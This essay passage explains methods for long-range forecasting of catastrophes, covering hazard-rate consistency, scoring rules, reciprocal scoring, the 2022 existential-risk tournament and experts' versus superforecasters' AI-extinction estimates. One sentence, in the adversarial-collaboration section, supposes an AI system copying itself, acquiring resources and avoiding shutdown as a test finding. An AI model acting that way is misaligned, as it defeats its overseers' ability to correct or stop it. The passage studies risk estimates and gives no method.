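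### Comparing one person's answers for different dates

Fixed dates also make it possible to check whether a person's answers are consistent. Suppose a woman says in 2026 that there is a 10% chance of a pandemic worse than COVID-19 by 2036. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of avoiding one for five decades is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so she should give about a 41% chance of one by 2076.

If she says 15% instead, she implies that the yearly hazard will fall from about 1.05% before 2036 to about 0.14% afterwards. She needs a reason to expect such a large fall. Better vaccines might be one, but her own death is not, because it will not make a pandemic less likely. An answer well above 41% would also need a reason, such as cheaper tools for engineering viruses.

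An answer that fails this check may still be right. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2040 might think that people will either lose control of it soon afterwards or learn to keep it safe. The hazard would then fall steeply for a reason unrelated to the forecaster.

People also often fail the check without thinking about death. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised their estimates too little for 10 and 25 years. They may have stayed too close to their first estimate. A low answer for 2076 is therefore weak evidence of a lifetime effect unless the shortfall is concentrated around the person's expected death.

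In 1997, the same project asked 34 people how likely it was that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares each group's average answers with those implied by a constant hazard, calculated from the group's ten-year answer.

| Years ahead | Proliferation experts | Constant hazard | Non-experts | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
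| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' averages stay fairly close to a constant hazard, while the non-experts' fall far below it. But averages can fall below a constant hazard even if every individual is consistent. If half of a group thinks nuclear war is impossible and the other half gives it a 26% chance per decade, the group's average starts at 13% and reaches only 48% after a century. Researchers therefore have to apply the check to each person's answers.

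### How accurate forecasts are after 25 years

A consistent set of forecasts can still be wrong, and few studies have tested forecasts over decades. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed past long-range forecasts and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score and few included probabilities.

Tetlock and colleagues' results are a partial exception. Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it better than other well-educated forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in border disputes and secession had no advantage in predicting them (0.097 compared with 0.092). Accuracy declined on both subjects as the forecast period lengthened, about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Averaging forecasts helped most at 25 years.

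This is evidence that some people can forecast some events 25 years ahead, but it is weak evidence about whether they can forecast catastrophes. The researchers deliberately chose events that change slowly, the samples were small, and 65% of the answers were zero because the scale offered nothing between zero and 10%. The proliferation experts also scored better than the non-experts on nuclear war, but only because they thought it less likely and none occurred. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse.

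### Questions that nobody can settle in time

A forecaster of 60 will probably never learn her score on a question about 2076, so a prize for accuracy gives her little reason to work hard on it. A 20-year-old might live to collect the prize. Such prizes could therefore lead older people to forecast less carefully than younger people, even if age had no effect on what they believed.

A proper scoring rule no longer rewards honesty when the question is about extinction, because organizers can pay forecasters only if humanity survives, and in that case the best answer was 0%. A forecaster who believes that extinction has a 10% chance by 2036 would maximize her prize by saying 0%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock conclude that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are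 hard to find.

The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score 0.980 and 0.998, although the first forecaster thought the disaster ten times as likely. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such events. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, or 4.6 for the first forecaster and 6.9 for the second. Logarithmic scoring is better for pandemics and nuclear wars that leave survivors, but it can't help with extinction because nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

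### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring lets organizers score forecasts before the outcome is known. They divide forecasters with good records into two teams, and each person earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly should give her own best estimate, because that is also her best guess at that team's median.

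Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain how rewarding forecasters for matching one another's answers can fail. Suppose three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They would win if they all said 500 million after careful modeling, but also if they all said zero without doing any work. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person whom the others know to be diligent, so that they have to work hard to match her answer.

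Forecasters might also ignore a useful fact because they think the other team has missed it. Large teams make this less of a problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another team's answers, should discourage people from letting their own life expectancy affect their estimates. A man with three years to live gains nothing by letting that lower his estimate for 2050, because the other team's answers don't depend on his health. But if both teams consist of older people who all expect disasters later than they should, they will be rewarded for predicting each other's biased answers.

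Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who predicted ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. They randomly assigned participants to compete for prizes based on either the real outcomes or how well they matched a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or to receive no reward for accuracy. The median standardized errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring therefore worked about as well as scoring against real outcomes, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates.

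The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, which were known within a month. On a question about 2100, neither team's forecasts can be checked against the outcome in this way. The experiment shows that people will work to match well-motivated forecasters, but it doesn't show that two teams will make accurate forecasts when nobody can check them.

A second study shows that agreement between skilled forecasting teams does not guarantee accuracy. Two teams of experienced forecasters, who never communicated with each other, estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19 and ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83). Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked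 as the best single policy. The teams' combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual total was just under 379,000.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about dates after 2030. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that persuaded others and made their forecasts more accurate.

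According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and the table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
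|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' answers imply that the yearly hazard is about 0.05% between 2030 and 2050 and slightly lower afterwards. The superforecasters' answers imply a much smaller hazard that rises nearly fivefold after 2050. These calculations are rough because they use group medians, but the groups seem to have disagreed about both how dangerous AI would be and when it would be most dangerous.

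Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. In their data, the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations for why so few people changed their minds. One recalled that replies took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details.

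The experts may also have been unrepresentative. Other commenters noted that about half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, did not settle who was right. Those who scored highest gave lower estimates of every risk, which could mean that the lower estimates are better. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher by predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

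Small probabilities are also hard to measure. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "one in a million", instead of percentages. An institute staff member thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but the institute had not tested them for it.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

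By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
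| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Although participants underestimated some technologies, both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world achieved. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. They did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants typically did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue.

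The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' near-term accuracy and their views on risks in 2100. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is a reason to give more weight to their views on how fast AI improves, but it doesn't show that they are right about whether AI will kill everyone. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

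### Short-term indicators and conditional questions

Short-term questions can also help people with opposing views find out what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 attempt to do this with 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The institute reports that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%.

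The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that even the best indicator could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. If independent testers found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the skeptics would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. But they thought there was only about a 1% chance of this finding, so they did not expect to change their minds.

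Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the project and, in Karger's view, largely understood one another, so poor communication doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The two groups differed greatly about timing. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI and the skeptics gave 30%. These outcomes included more than extinction, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, many of the skeptics evidently believed that AI could eventually be very dangerous. For them, the priority of AI risk depends on how much the later future matters and whether early work would help, and better forecasts for 2030 wouldn't answer either question.

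Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, can separate beliefs about timing from beliefs about danger. After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six, so different beliefs about timing seem to explain only part of the gap. The comparison is rough, because the original question was about extinction caused by AI and the conditional one was about extinction from any cause.

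Answers to conditional questions can mislead people who use them to decide what to spend money on. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose them in a severe pandemic, so a forecaster could reasonably expect more deaths if there is a mandate, even if she thinks masks save lives. To measure the policy's effect, organizers should ask what would happen if the government imposed a mandate immediately and nothing else changed at first.

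### Common errors about AI timelines

None of these methods prevents people from misreading the evidence. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded that July, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord describes 14 errors people make about when AI will match or surpass humans. The table groups them by their likely effect.

| Likely effect | Errors on Ord's list |
|---|---|
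| Expecting AI too soon | Treating AI research as a series of small improvements; treating it as just programming; forecasting what could happen instead of what will; assuming the current benchmark is the last one; extending trends without knowing where the finish line is; assuming money and computing power will keep growing at the same rate; confusing intelligence with practical ability; assuming all abilities arrive together; trusting models that seem impressive |
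| Misreading forecasts | Ignoring the uncertainty around a single date; dismissing experts who disagree; using the same words for different milestones |
| Acting badly on forecasts | Using uncertainty as an excuse to carry on as usual; choosing the plan one would regret least over the one that would do most good |

Most of these errors make AI seem closer than it is, and Ord expects it later than many in the field do. The tournament's participants made the opposite error and expected AI to reach benchmarks later than it did, so someone who corrected only for the errors on Ord's list could end up with dates that are too late. Ord could still be right, because nobody knows how many more benchmarks AI has to master before it can transform the world.

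Ignoring uncertainty is especially misleading for people who compare a forecast with their own life expectancy. In Wiblin's interview, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI capable of taking over the world, with an 80% chance that it arrives between about three years and more than 100 years after the interview. A man who expects to die in 2036 might conclude from the median that he will not live to see it. But if the probability that it has arrived rises evenly from 10% in 2029 to 50% in 2038, he has about a 40% chance of being alive when it does.

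The last two errors on the list concern decisions, and more accurate forecast dates would not correct them. Ord's example is a five-year project that AI might make obsolete before it is finished. Even if this risk halves the project's expected value, the project is still a better choice than a quick one if it would otherwise do ten times as much good. None of the 14 errors involves the forecaster's own lifespan.

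### An experiment to detect lifetime effects

To find out whether people's expected lifespans distort their forecasts, researchers could ask participants aged 25 to 80 to estimate the chance of a pandemic worse than COVID-19 by 2036, 2046 and so on up to 2096. Everyone would forecast for the same dates, but participants would differ in which dates they expected to live to see. Researchers should ask how long participants expect to live in a separate session, so that the question doesn't make them think about death while forecasting or reveal the study's purpose. Half of the participants should start with the earliest date and half with the latest, since people tend to stay close to their first answer.

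Suppose a woman of 75 expects to die around 2038. She gives the pandemic a 10% chance by 2036, 12% by 2046 and 14% by 2056. A 35-year-old with the same information gives 10%, 19% and 27%, which fits a constant risk of 10% per decade. The older woman's answers imply that the risk per decade falls by more than three-quarters after 2036, close to when she expects to die. One person could have a good reason for expecting such a fall, but if it consistently came later for people who expected to live longer, that would be strong evidence of distortion.

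Researchers need separate questions to measure how much priority people give a risk, preferably in another session and with half of the participants answering them before the questions about probability. Researchers could tell everyone that a pandemic is equally likely in each decade and would kill the same number of people. Participants would then divide a fixed budget between local hospitals and a program that prevents pandemics in only one decade, which would vary from question to question. If they gave less to the program once its decade fell after their own expected death, and ordinary discounting could not explain the drop, their expected lifespan would be affecting the weight they give the risk. This would be an error only if it conflicted with their other values.

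Researchers could also test cause and effect by giving a random half of the participants accurate survival figures for people of their age and health, since many people misjudge how long they will live. If people who learned that they would probably live longer than they had thought then raised their estimates for 2056, they would be making the same mistake as the retired nurse whose forecast changed with her scan. The study would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1 between two equal groups, and more to compare that effect across ages.

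Some existing studies contain parts of this design. Barnfield's experiment varied the timing of benefits and asked people how long they expected to live, but it measured policy choices rather than beliefs about risk. Tetlock and colleagues' questions about nuclear war covered dates before and after most adults' deaths. The hazard implied by the experts' averages was highest between 25 and 50 years ahead and lower after that, which might reflect a lifetime effect. But there were only 11 experts, they answered to the nearest 10%, and disagreement among them could produce the same pattern.

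The 2022 tournament measured both probability and priority, but its questions about money did not vary the date of the danger. The institute could run a cheap first test by asking its participants how long they expect to live and comparing their answers with their forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100.
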